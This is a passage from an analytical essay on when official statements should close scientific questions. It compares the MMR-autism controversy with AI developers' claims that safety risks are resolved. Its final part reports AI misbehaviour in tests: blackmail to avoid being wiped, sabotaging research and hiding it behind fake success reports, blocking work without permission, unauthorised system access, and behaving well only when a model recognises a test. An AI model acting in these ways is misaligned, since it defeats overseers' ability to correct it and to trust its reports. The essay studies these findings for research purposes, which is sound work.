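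Each topic would need several comparison topics without a statement. Azoulay and colleagues' method would work here. Researchers would take the papers that the panel reviewed, use software to find related work, and match the resulting subfield with others that had similar numbers of papers and grants over the previous five years. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues made a similar but simpler comparison of gun research with research on other leading causes of death.

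The effect of a statement would then be

(activity after ÷ activity before) ÷ (the same ratio for the comparison topics).

Suppose grants on the topics with statements rise from 100 to 160, while grants on the comparison topics rise by 40 per cent because the funder has more to spend. The effect is then 1.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.14, which is an increase of 14 per cent rather than 60.

Matching cannot remove every difference between the topics a panel chose and those it did not. A panel with more requests than it can handle could solve this by drawing lots to decide which topics to review first. The topics still waiting would be an almost ideal comparison group.

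Six statements would be far too few to detect a one-fifth fall in grants. If each topic had about 20 grants in the three years before its statement, researchers would need about 18 topics for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, even if the counts varied only by chance. Activity on a topic also rises and falls for unrelated reasons. If these typically changed it by about half in either direction, the study would need about 60 topics.

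The researchers would have to measure several things, because a total can hide the change that matters.

| Measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Grant applications, and the share that succeed | Whether researchers stop applying or funders stop paying |
| Papers on the closed question, counted separately from papers on the gaps that the panel listed | Whether research stopped or moved to the listed gaps |
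| First-time authors in the subfield | Whether outsiders stay away, as they did from the stars' subfields |
| Size and design of new studies | Whether anyone could still detect an error |
| Papers that dispute the statement, and their authors' later grants and jobs | Whether dissent becomes rarer or more costly |

The people who decide which grants and papers belong to a topic should not know the date of the statement, because these decisions take judgement. Nishijima and colleagues' two coders disagreed about 50 projects, and a third person had to decide. An agency's own categories are unreliable for this because the agency can redefine them. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes how NIH's reviews of its grants in 2025 changed what the government counts as minority health research.

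The study should follow grants for at least five years and papers for ten. It should also record which statements later proved wrong, because a fall in research after a correct statement may simply save money. To find projects that researchers considered but never wrote up, the team could list everyone who had published on a topic in the five years before the statement, see what they worked on next, and ask those who left the topic why.

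## When closing a question is right: vaccines and autism

A fall in research after an official statement is a benefit if the statement is correct, because money and scientists can move to open questions. Suppose a funder thinks that another study of vaccines has one chance in 1,000 of finding a cause of autism, and that a study of some other suspected cause has one chance in 20. The funder should choose the vaccine study only if its discovery would be more than 50 times as valuable as the other study's.

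Endless testing can also do harm by producing false alarms. By the usual statistical standard, a study of a harmless vaccine has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to show that it causes a disease. If researchers run 20 independent studies, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. If each study makes ten separate comparisons, for different vaccines or groups of children, the chance rises above 99 per cent. Parents who hear about such a result may refuse a vaccine that would have protected their child.

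Some people also have a financial interest in keeping a question open. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), describe how tobacco companies and opponents of environmental regulation manufactured doubt about well-supported findings. Politicians waiting for scientists to agree would do nothing as long as some appeared to disagree, so these groups did not need to win the scientific argument. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." From 1979 to 1985 the physicist Frederick Seitz ran a programme that gave scientists $45 million from the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds for medical research, some of which was useful for pointing to other causes of disease. An official statement that a question is settled makes this strategy harder.

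Ethyl could have used all these arguments in 1926 to stop research on leaded petrol. They justify closing a question only if the evidence is good enough, as it was for rejecting the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.

### The 1998 paper

In February 1998 the *Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and his colleagues. It described 12 children with bowel symptoms and developmental disorders. For eight of them, parents or doctors recalled that the behavioural problems had begun around the time of the MMR vaccination. The Institute of Medicine's *Immunization Safety Review* (2004) notes that Wakefield and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved a link.

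Such timing is weak evidence because parents often first notice autism in a child's second year, soon after several vaccinations, as the psychologist Helen Tager-Flusberg told KFF Health News. Suppose 600,000 children a year get the vaccine shortly after their first birthday, and one in 200 is autistic. If parents notice the first signs at random times over the following year, about 115 families will notice them within two weeks of the injection by chance. A clinic that attracts worried families could easily see eight of them.

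At a press conference, Wakefield recommended separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella. The share of young children in England who had received MMR fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to 80 per cent in 2003–04.

The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that lawyers preparing a case against vaccine manufacturers had been paying Wakefield. The paper described all 12 children as previously normal, but Deer found that five had records of earlier developmental concerns. In January 2010 Britain's General Medical Council found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly, and the *Lancet* retracted the paper days later. The misconduct is a reason to ignore the paper, but it does not show that MMR is harmless. Other researchers had to establish that, and had mostly done so before the retraction.

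### The advice on research money

At the request of two US health agencies, NIH and the CDC, an Institute of Medicine committee examined whether autism is caused by the MMR vaccine or by thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury that was used in some other vaccines. The committee began from a neutral position and could find that the evidence favoured a causal link, favoured rejecting one, or was inadequate.

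In 2001 the committee found that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between MMR and autism, but was inadequate to accept or reject one for thimerosal because nobody had published a population study of it. By 2004 five studies from Sweden, Denmark, Britain and the United States had found no association between thimerosal and autism, so the committee rejected that link too. For MMR it now had 14 studies that found no association. Two other studies, both by Mark and David Geier, a father and son who campaigned against thimerosal, did find one. The committee judged their methods so flawed and opaque that nobody could interpret the results.

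The committee called for much more research on autism but advised against "a significant investment" in studies of vaccines as a cause. It wanted the money to go to "the most promising areas". Its reasons were the lack of evidence for a link and the danger that unsupported suspicions would lead parents to reject vaccines. The second concern does not seem to have influenced the scientific verdict, since a committee that simply wanted to reassure parents would hardly have called the thimerosal evidence inadequate in 2001.

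The report also noted that population studies could not rule out vaccines contributing to autism in a very small group of unusually susceptible children, although there was no evidence that they do. The CDC (2004) left this caveat out of its list of the report's key conclusions, which stated that neither MMR nor thimerosal was associated with autism.

The committee recommended continued use of large medical databases to look for harm from vaccines, and asked researchers to track the prevalence of autism as children's exposure to thimerosal fell. US manufacturers had almost eliminated the preservative from routine infant vaccines by 2001, cutting the most mercury a baby could receive from them by six months of age from 187.5 micrograms to less than 3. A fall in autism prevalence would have been a good reason to reopen the question, but in 2008 Schechter and Grether reported that it had kept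 rising in California.

The government's spending plans eventually followed the committee's advice. In January 2009 the federal panel that coordinates autism research removed two proposed vaccine studies from its strategic plan. The charity Autism Speaks withdrew its support for the plan in protest. Alison Singer, one of its executives, resigned from the charity so that she could vote against the studies.

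### The larger studies

Research on vaccines and autism continued after 2004, much of it using health records that governments and insurers already collected. The largest MMR study available to the 2004 committee came from Denmark, where Madsen and colleagues compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children in 2002. Hviid and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with children born later. In 2025, Andersson and colleagues studied aluminium, an ingredient of many other infant vaccines. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) reports an American study of whether children who received MMR before age two were more likely to be diagnosed with autism.

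| Study | Children | Result for autism (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2002, MMR | 537,303 | Risk 8 per cent lower with the vaccine (32 per cent lower to 24 per cent higher) |
| Denmark, 2019, MMR | 657,461 | Risk 7 per cent lower with the vaccine (15 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher) |
| Denmark, 2025, aluminium | 1.2 million | Risk 7 per cent lower for each extra milligram (11 to 3 per cent lower) |
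| United States, 2026, MMR before age two | Over 2.5 million | No increase in risk |

These results do not mean that vaccines prevent autism. Parents who notice early signs of autism may delay or refuse vaccination, which would raise the autism rate among unvaccinated children and could hide a real harm. Jain and colleagues found evidence of this in a 2015 study of 95,727 American children with older siblings. By age two, 73 per cent of those with an autistic older sibling had received MMR, compared with 84 per cent of the others. But even among the 1,929 children with an autistic older sibling, who were at higher risk, vaccination did not increase the risk of an autism diagnosis.

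The 2019 Danish study also limits how large an undetected harm could be. About 1 per cent of the children had an autism diagnosis. The top of the study's range was a 2 per cent relative increase in that risk, which would mean one extra case for every 5,000 vaccinated children. Harm to a smaller susceptible group could still go undetected, as the committee warned, but the same is true of almost any medicine.

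### The official reopening

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for about 20 years, became US health secretary in 2025. At the time, the CDC's website still said that studies had shown "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism". On 19 November 2025, the agency changed the page on Kennedy's orders. Drug Topics' *CDC Updates Web Page* (2025) quotes the new text, which calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim" because studies "have not ruled out the possibility". Fitch's *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism* (2025) reports that the page also claimed health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

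By this standard nobody could call any vaccine safe. But the old wording did have a weakness, because it covered all vaccines, whereas most of the evidence concerned MMR and thimerosal. In 2012 an Institute of Medicine committee found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. This was a reason to name the vaccines that researchers had studied well and to study the others, but it didn't justify describing the MMR question as open.

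The Danish aluminium study addressed part of this gap, since many infant vaccines contain aluminium. In August 2025, Kennedy demanded that *Annals of Internal Medicine* retract the study, but the journal refused.

Much of the new federal research has taken place in private. KFF Health News' *Engineering School To Study Debunked Claim That Vaccines Cause Autism* reports that in September 2025 the health department announced a no-bid contract for Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute to study vaccines and autism. According to KION, Kennedy told senators that David Geier was working on federal vaccine data as a contractor. Seitz and Tahir (2026), in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records*, describe a plan to obtain millions of patients' records through organisations that help hospitals share them.

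*Inside RFK Jrs push to dismantle decades of US vaccine policy*, a Reuters investigation published in The Standard, draws on interviews with 16 current and former officials. It reports that Kennedy proposed spending $5 billion on the question in early 2026, more than a tenth of NIH's annual budget. He dropped the idea after NIH's director argued that the agency was already spending enough on research into the causes of autism. Kennedy's aides also asked for access to a drug safety database covering more than 100 million Americans, partly to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. Officials at first refused, fearing a "fishing expedition".

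Comparing recorded autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children can mislead, because vaccinated children generally see doctors more often. Suppose 3 per cent of children in both groups are autistic, but doctors diagnose 90 per cent of the autistic children in the vaccinated group and only 60 per cent in the unvaccinated group. The recorded rates will be 2.7 per cent and 1.8 per cent, so a harmless vaccine will appear to raise the risk by half.

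By mid-August 2026 Kennedy's project had produced no evidence of a link, according to KFF Health News' *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*. Tager-Flusberg called it "about the most closed project that I've ever heard of". NIH had separately awarded universities about $50 million for autism research, but most of those studies will take several more years. Kennedy had also replaced the members of the federal panel that dropped the vaccine studies in 2009. The new panel suggested in a July plan that researchers had focused too much on genetics.

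Reopening the question has also taken money from other autism research. Center for Health Journalism's *In search for autism's causes, look at genes, not vaccines, researchers say* cites a ProPublica count of more than 50 autism-related studies that lost their funding under Kennedy. Some were investigating better-supported possible causes, such as air pollution and industrial solvents.

Scientific and medical bodies have rejected the new position. A week after the CDC changed its page, a group of autism and disability organisations called the new wording false in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025). The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued over Kennedy's decision to recommend fewer childhood vaccines. A federal judge blocked the decision in March 2026, and the government appealed. In July the CDC revised its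 page again, but *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the disputed claim remained. On 10 August President Trump ordered fewer childhood vaccines and the separation of MMR into three injections, which Wakefield had recommended in 1998.

The CDC counted 3,134 measles cases in the United States between January and 3 September 2026, according to Autism Policy and Politics' *Measles, Early September 2026* (2026). Technology Networks reports that case numbers are the highest since 1991 and that 93 per cent of infections were in unvaccinated people. Fear of autism is only one reason parents refuse vaccines, so these figures do not show how many cases that fear caused.

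### Can anyone identify harmful dissent?

Each side accuses the other of serving private interests. Lawyers who wanted to sue vaccine manufacturers paid Wakefield. According to ProPublica, Kennedy argues that manufacturers, researchers and regulators all have an interest in hiding harm. Manufacturers benefited when officials rejected the link, just as Ethyl benefited from the 1926 finding. So knowing who benefits isn't enough to tell manufactured doubt from a justified objection.

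The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed a more precise test in 2015. They had climate science in mind, where scientists lose time answering repeated attacks and may avoid controversial subjects or understate their results. On their account, dissent from a scientific claim harms science if it meets all four of these conditions:

- Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences.
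- The dissenting research breaks established standards of the field.
- It goes too far to protect producers from unnecessary restrictions, at the public's expense.
- The producers and the public are largely different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject this test in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018). They argue that a useful test must catch harmful dissent without catching legitimate dissent, and that no existing test does, partly because scientists can reasonably disagree about which standards apply and which risks matter most. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy than suppress dissent.

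Wakefield's paper meets Biddle and Leuschner's first two conditions for harmful dissent, because rejecting a safe vaccine leads to measles and the paper broke basic rules of research. But it fails the third, since it threatened the manufacturers instead of protecting them. Biddle and Leuschner offered their conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so Wakefield's dissent may still be harmful, but their test cannot identify it. Clair Patterson's work on lead would correctly not have counted as harmful under the test, but only because it also threatened producers and so failed the third condition. In 1965 some toxicologists thought that he had broken their field's standards, and they could have judged the second condition met.

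Suppressing dissent is tempting when the dissent does obvious harm. Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential* cites an estimate that more than 300,000 people died because South Africa's government acted on the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. The *South African Medical Journal* eventually stopped publishing articles that defended the theory.

In *Does it Harm Science to Suppress Dissenting Evidence?*, Coates tested such a policy with a version of Zollman's model. Ten scientists choose between two methods, which succeed 50 and 51 per cent of the time. In one version, a journal publishes results at random. In the other, reviewers block a result if all of them think it supports the method they consider worse. The reviewers don't consider the quality of the research.

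In 3,000 simulations of each setting, blocking dissent usually made scientists agree sooner but less often on the better method. After a few unlucky early results, most of them could come to prefer the worse method, and reviewers would then block the evidence that might have corrected them. This happened even if scientists occasionally tested the method they thought worse. Blocking was still the worse policy after adding one biased researcher, who exaggerated the worse method's success rate by three percentage points. It did better only when at least three such researchers joined ten honest ones, and both policies performed badly in those cases.

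The result depended heavily on when the journal began to block dissent. If it first published at random for long enough, the scientists found the better method just as often as with random publication throughout, and they agreed sooner. Coates suggests that this might justify the South African journal's decision, but the model cannot show how much evidence is enough. The model also doesn't describe what the Institute of Medicine did in 2004, when its committee advised funders to spend their money elsewhere but did not ask journals to reject papers.

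### How to recognise a justified closure

The evidence behind the 2004 report differed from the evidence behind the 1926 finding in ways that did not depend on who benefited.

| | Leaded petrol, 1926 | MMR and autism, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that found no harm | One, by a government team | 14, by many separate teams |
| Where | Two American cities | Countries including Britain, Denmark, Finland, Japan and the United States |
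| Largest study | 252 men, of whom 134 used or handled the fuel | 537,303 children |
| Critics' access to data | A published report, but no public money to collect more | Critics used federal vaccine data for their own analyses |
| Later research | Paid for almost entirely by the sellers | Paid for by governments, charities and others in several countries |

Most of this was visible at the time. The 1926 committee acknowledged the limits of its study, and the 2004 committee listed the studies it relied on. Only the last row depended on later events, though a reader in 1926 could already see that nobody had promised public money for further work. In 2001, the Institute of Medicine committee reached different verdicts on MMR and thimerosal, which shows that experts can make such distinctions without hindsight.

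But the comparison was chosen after everyone knew which finding was wrong, so it needs testing on other cases. It works fairly well on the 1984 cholesterol statement, which had much stronger evidence for lowering high cholesterol than for putting everyone on a low-fat diet. It also counts against WHO's confidence in 1956 that spraying would end malaria, because field studies had already found places where spraying did not work.

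Peptic ulcers are a harder case, because Palmer's study was large and still missed the bacteria. Many large studies can fail in the same way if their methods share a flaw. By 2004 the vaccine research had some protection against this, because different methods had given the same answer. Kaye and colleagues, for example, had found in 2001 that autism diagnoses among young British boys rose almost fourfold between the 1988 and 1993 birth cohorts, while the share receiving MMR stayed above 95 per cent. The vaccine could not explain the rise, because nearly all the boys received it throughout, though a change in diagnosis could. Judging whether studies share a flaw takes more expertise than counting them, and outsiders may have to rely on critics to point one out.

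An official statement made before there is enough evidence to close a question can also turn out to be correct. In March 1998, a month after Wakefield's paper appeared, experts convened by Britain's Medical Research Council reported no evidence of a link between MMR and autism. The first large British study, of 498 autistic children, did not appear until June 1999. It was right to advise parents in 1998 to keep vaccinating, because measles was a known danger and the link with autism was a guess. But the question still needed research, and the British public had learned only two years earlier, after years of official reassurance, that BSE could infect people.

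## AI companies' claims that a risk has been dealt with

In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that his company had mitigated serious mental health problems linked to its chatbot, ChatGPT. By early 2026 a few researchers had concluded that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, was nearly solved. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its recent Claude AI models never resorted to blackmail in a test that earlier ones had often failed.

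These claims differ in scope. Anthropic's result concerns one set of fictional scenarios. Altman's announcement concerned a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a claim about alignment in general covers systems that nobody has built yet. Only Altman's came close to an official declaration that a risk was resolved, because he spoke for the company and used the claim to justify relaxing restrictions.

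### The blackmail test

The test gives an AI model control of a fictional company's email. In one version, the model learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop this. The researchers first wrote thousands of similar temptations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the model resisted. They then tried examples that also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and finally trained the model to advise users who faced dilemmas of their own. The table shows how often the model misbehaved afterwards, averaged over scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

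| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The model resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The model resists and explains its reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on imitations of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. Although the advice examples were less like the test, training on them improved the audit results as well.

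Anthropic had trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's public summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports perfect scores for every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward, so the first of these scores came from a model trained on imitations of the test. The later models' scores are better evidence, although those models may have been trained on text about the test, which Anthropic published in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on models that had finished their initial training before the test was published.

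*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging about alignment training as a whole. Jack Lindsey, who works on understanding what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote in December that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, since some training methods can generalise well even if most do not.

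Anthropic kept the main caveats from the technical report in its public summary and did not present the perfect scores as settling the problem. It said that fully aligning highly intelligent models is "still an unsolved problem" and that its audits cannot rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some situation.

### ChatGPT and mental health

On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote on the social network X, without giving any data, that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. Long conversations with the chatbot had reportedly worsened some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

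Two weeks later, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. In a test using difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model met the company's standard 91 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for its predecessor.

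The test results support Altman's claim that the problem had shrunk, but not that it had shrunk enough to relax restrictions. OpenAI set the standard and chose the conversations. It chose difficult ones, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower than the remaining 9 per cent. The test also measured ChatGPT's answers, not what happened to the people who received them. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, responded in the *New York Times* that the public needed proof and asked the company to publish figures regularly.

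Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 accused OpenAI of causing psychological harm, four of them over suicides. A family had already sued in August over the death of a 16-year-old. All these deaths came before Altman's announcement, so the cases cannot show whether the changes he described worked. But a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which outside researchers cannot do.

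### Is alignment nearly solved?

The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* gives his reasons. He argues that AI systems now learn a good deal about human values from the human writing in their training data, whereas researchers once expected to instil those values by trial and error. He also argues that progress is gradual enough for developers to fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

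In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

Anyone who accepts the lower estimate should expect further research to reduce the risk by less. A research programme that removes a tenth of the risk would lower the chance of extinction by 4.5 percentage points if the risk is 45 per cent, but by only 0.65 points if it is 6.5 per cent. A researcher might sensibly choose another problem in the second case. But 0.65 points is still about one chance in 150 of preventing human extinction, so the lower estimate gives little reason for everyone to stop.

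Garriga-Alonso's departure resembles the way researchers dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers without any official ruling. He judged the evidence for himself. If many others did the same and left, alignment research could shrink without any company announcing that the problem was solved.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is also optimistic, but he called his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Claude models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. He also cites the near-disappearance of blackmail and similar behaviour since Sonnet 4.5, but this is weaker evidence because of how Anthropic had trained that model.

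Leike thinks researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. Once models act in ways people cannot follow, many current methods will no longer work the same way. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 on a related problem, supervising tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress.

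Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for stress-testing alignment, drew a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues. He considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* in early September 2026. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (2026) quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes a passage on the basic difficulty, which is that smarter machines encounter situations increasingly unlike their training, and the values they learned may not carry over. Mowshowitz's commentary on the essay (2026) quotes Pachocki's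 promise that OpenAI will hold back further scaling if necessary, and his belief that broader measures are also needed.

These researchers disagree mostly about how far findings on present models apply to later ones, and less about the present models themselves. Garriga-Alonso expects gradual progress to continue. Leike, Hubinger and Pachocki think that systems smarter than people will pose a different problem, and tests of today's models can't show whether that is true.

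Leike and Pachocki both hope that AI systems will do much of the remaining research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. AI agents devised training methods for small, openly available models, and for all ten faults the best method improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and human researchers $150. On the seven faults for which people had submitted ideas, the agents' best method did better than any of those ideas, though people could not revise theirs after seeing results.

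If research becomes that cheap, someone might keep testing a possibility that others have dismissed. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing tests can measure, and those tests can't measure the hard problem Leike describes. A reader who commented on Leike's essay also argued that human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake. The field could then lose the variety that kept some of Zollman's simulated researchers testing the better method.

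### Why a perfect score is weak evidence

An AI model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 20 per cent of real situations of a certain kind, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in 1 per cent of test runs, and there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 runs will show no misbehaviour.

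Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero for misalignment on Anthropic's tests but had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda's team, reports that Lindsey's group at Anthropic responded by altering the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, which helped with an audit before release.

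Leike thinks this problem explains only a small part of the recent improvement. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that some of the training data made the model much more likely to suspect it was being tested. After the company removed that data, the model was less suspicious and behaved better. If its good behaviour had depended mainly on recognising tests, it should have behaved worse.

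Developers cannot reliably tell whether a model suspects a test by asking it or reading its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one AI system to translate a model's internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. Using this method, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so.

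A test score also becomes less informative if developers train the model to raise it. Suppose 90 per cent of well-aligned models would pass a test but only 10 per cent of badly aligned ones would. Someone who initially thought a model was equally likely to be well or badly aligned should be 90 per cent confident that it is well aligned if it passes. If training on similar scenarios lets 80 per cent of badly aligned models pass, that confidence should be only about 53 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single test did not generalise, so they required their agents to improve on three to five tests at once.

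Even an honest result on one test may reveal little about a slightly different situation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure after Anthropic had reported progress on blackmail. In one scenario, a research team plans to remove part of an AI model's ability to examine itself and overrules an AI agent that objects. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of these, it hid what it had done, for example by feeding the program zeros and then reporting a successful run.

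Claude models did not hide their interference in this scenario, but Claude Opus 4.6 changed or blocked the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that provoked misbehaviour, so these rates do not apply to everyday use. The reassuring results are also uncertain because the samples are small. A model that never secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs could still do so up to 16 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

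Results can also go out of date. Leaded petrol was much the same product in 1936 as in 1926, whereas AI companies replace their leading models several times a year. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A safety finding that relied on reading an older model's reasoning may therefore not apply to its successor. A sensible condition for reopening the question would require new tests whenever a model outperforms its predecessor by a stated amount, even if nothing has gone wrong.

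Events in the summer of 2026 showed that the blackmail scores had settled little. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A faulty test environment had connected the models to the internet, and for the test Anthropic had turned off their usual safeguards against hacking. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed poor operational security but also identified two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

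### Who can check the companies' claims

Outsiders can test any model a company has released. Lynch and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, examined models from six developers. They put the transcripts online so readers can judge the misbehaviour for themselves.

Outsiders usually cannot examine a model before its release or see the data that shaped it. Leike reports that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and that Anthropic mitigated most of it before release. Someone testing only the released model could not have discovered this. Sonnet 4.5 had a near-zero blackmail rate, but outsiders could not tell from that score that Anthropic had trained the model on similar scenarios. OpenAI likewise controls the conversation records needed to check its mental health figures. The Kettering Laboratory was in a similar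 position for decades, as the main source of data on leaded petrol.

AI companies sometimes invite outside scrutiny. The UK AI Security Institute published its own account of the Claude Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, nearly four weeks before Anthropic described its response. Anthropic also plans an independent review of the summer's incidents with METR, which evaluates AI models. These arrangements are useful, but a company may not invite a review when it most wants to avoid one. Petrol companies chose which questions their laboratory studied, and AI companies could exert similar control by choosing what reviewers may see.

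Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for several openly available models, so other researchers can look for flaws in the method. But those researchers cannot apply it to Claude without access to Claude's internal activity.

### What the companies publish

The companies have published a good deal that makes them look bad. Anthropic itself reported the blackmail, and then the summer's security incidents. In October it published a report on unintended actions during tests and internal use, which is listed on its *Alignment* research page. OpenAI published its finding that its newer model was harder to monitor. A company that wanted everyone to consider alignment solved would be unlikely to publish any of this.

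The published failures don't show how many others stayed private. Companies may be more willing to disclose a fault once they have reduced it. Anthropic, for instance, explained the blackmail alongside methods that had almost eliminated it. A complete record would include every safety test a company ran on a model, even those it abandoned, and would list each test before anyone knew the result. Medical researchers register trials in advance for the same reason. A register would have made the unpublished Minnesota diet trial harder to overlook.

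There is little evidence about pressure on individual authors. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025, he noted in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he had shown the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he was speaking only for himself. He may have done this simply as a courtesy. A comparison of drafts with published versions would be stronger evidence if it showed that warnings had been removed.

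### Staff who disagree

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, decided to leave the AI industry because he feared that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could control. In a newsletter on OpenAI's essay, Parekh (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s report and quotes Coxon's warning that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already."

Coxon resigned, so his case is not evidence that Anthropic punishes critics. Resignations can still weaken research, because people who leave a company lose access to its unreleased models and internal data. If the most worried researchers are the most likely to leave, those who remain will on average be more confident that the risk is under control, even without new evidence.

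In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month, complaining publicly that safety had become less important there than new products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. An AI researcher who falls out with one developer can often work for another, whereas Clair Patterson had no rival petrol company to turn to when he lost his contracts over lead.

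Some of the strongest warnings come from people who kept senior jobs, such as Pachocki and Hubinger. Their cases show that a company can tolerate such warnings in public, at least from prominent employees, but not how safe a junior researcher would feel giving one or disputing a particular product launch.

Other researchers have gone to work on alignment outside the companies because they think it is far from solved. In *Returning to ARC*, a post about going back to the Alignment Research Center, a researcher warns that many current methods may fail at about the same time, once people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. In June 2026, members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus founded the non-profit Sequent because they doubted alignment would be ready in time for superintelligent AI.

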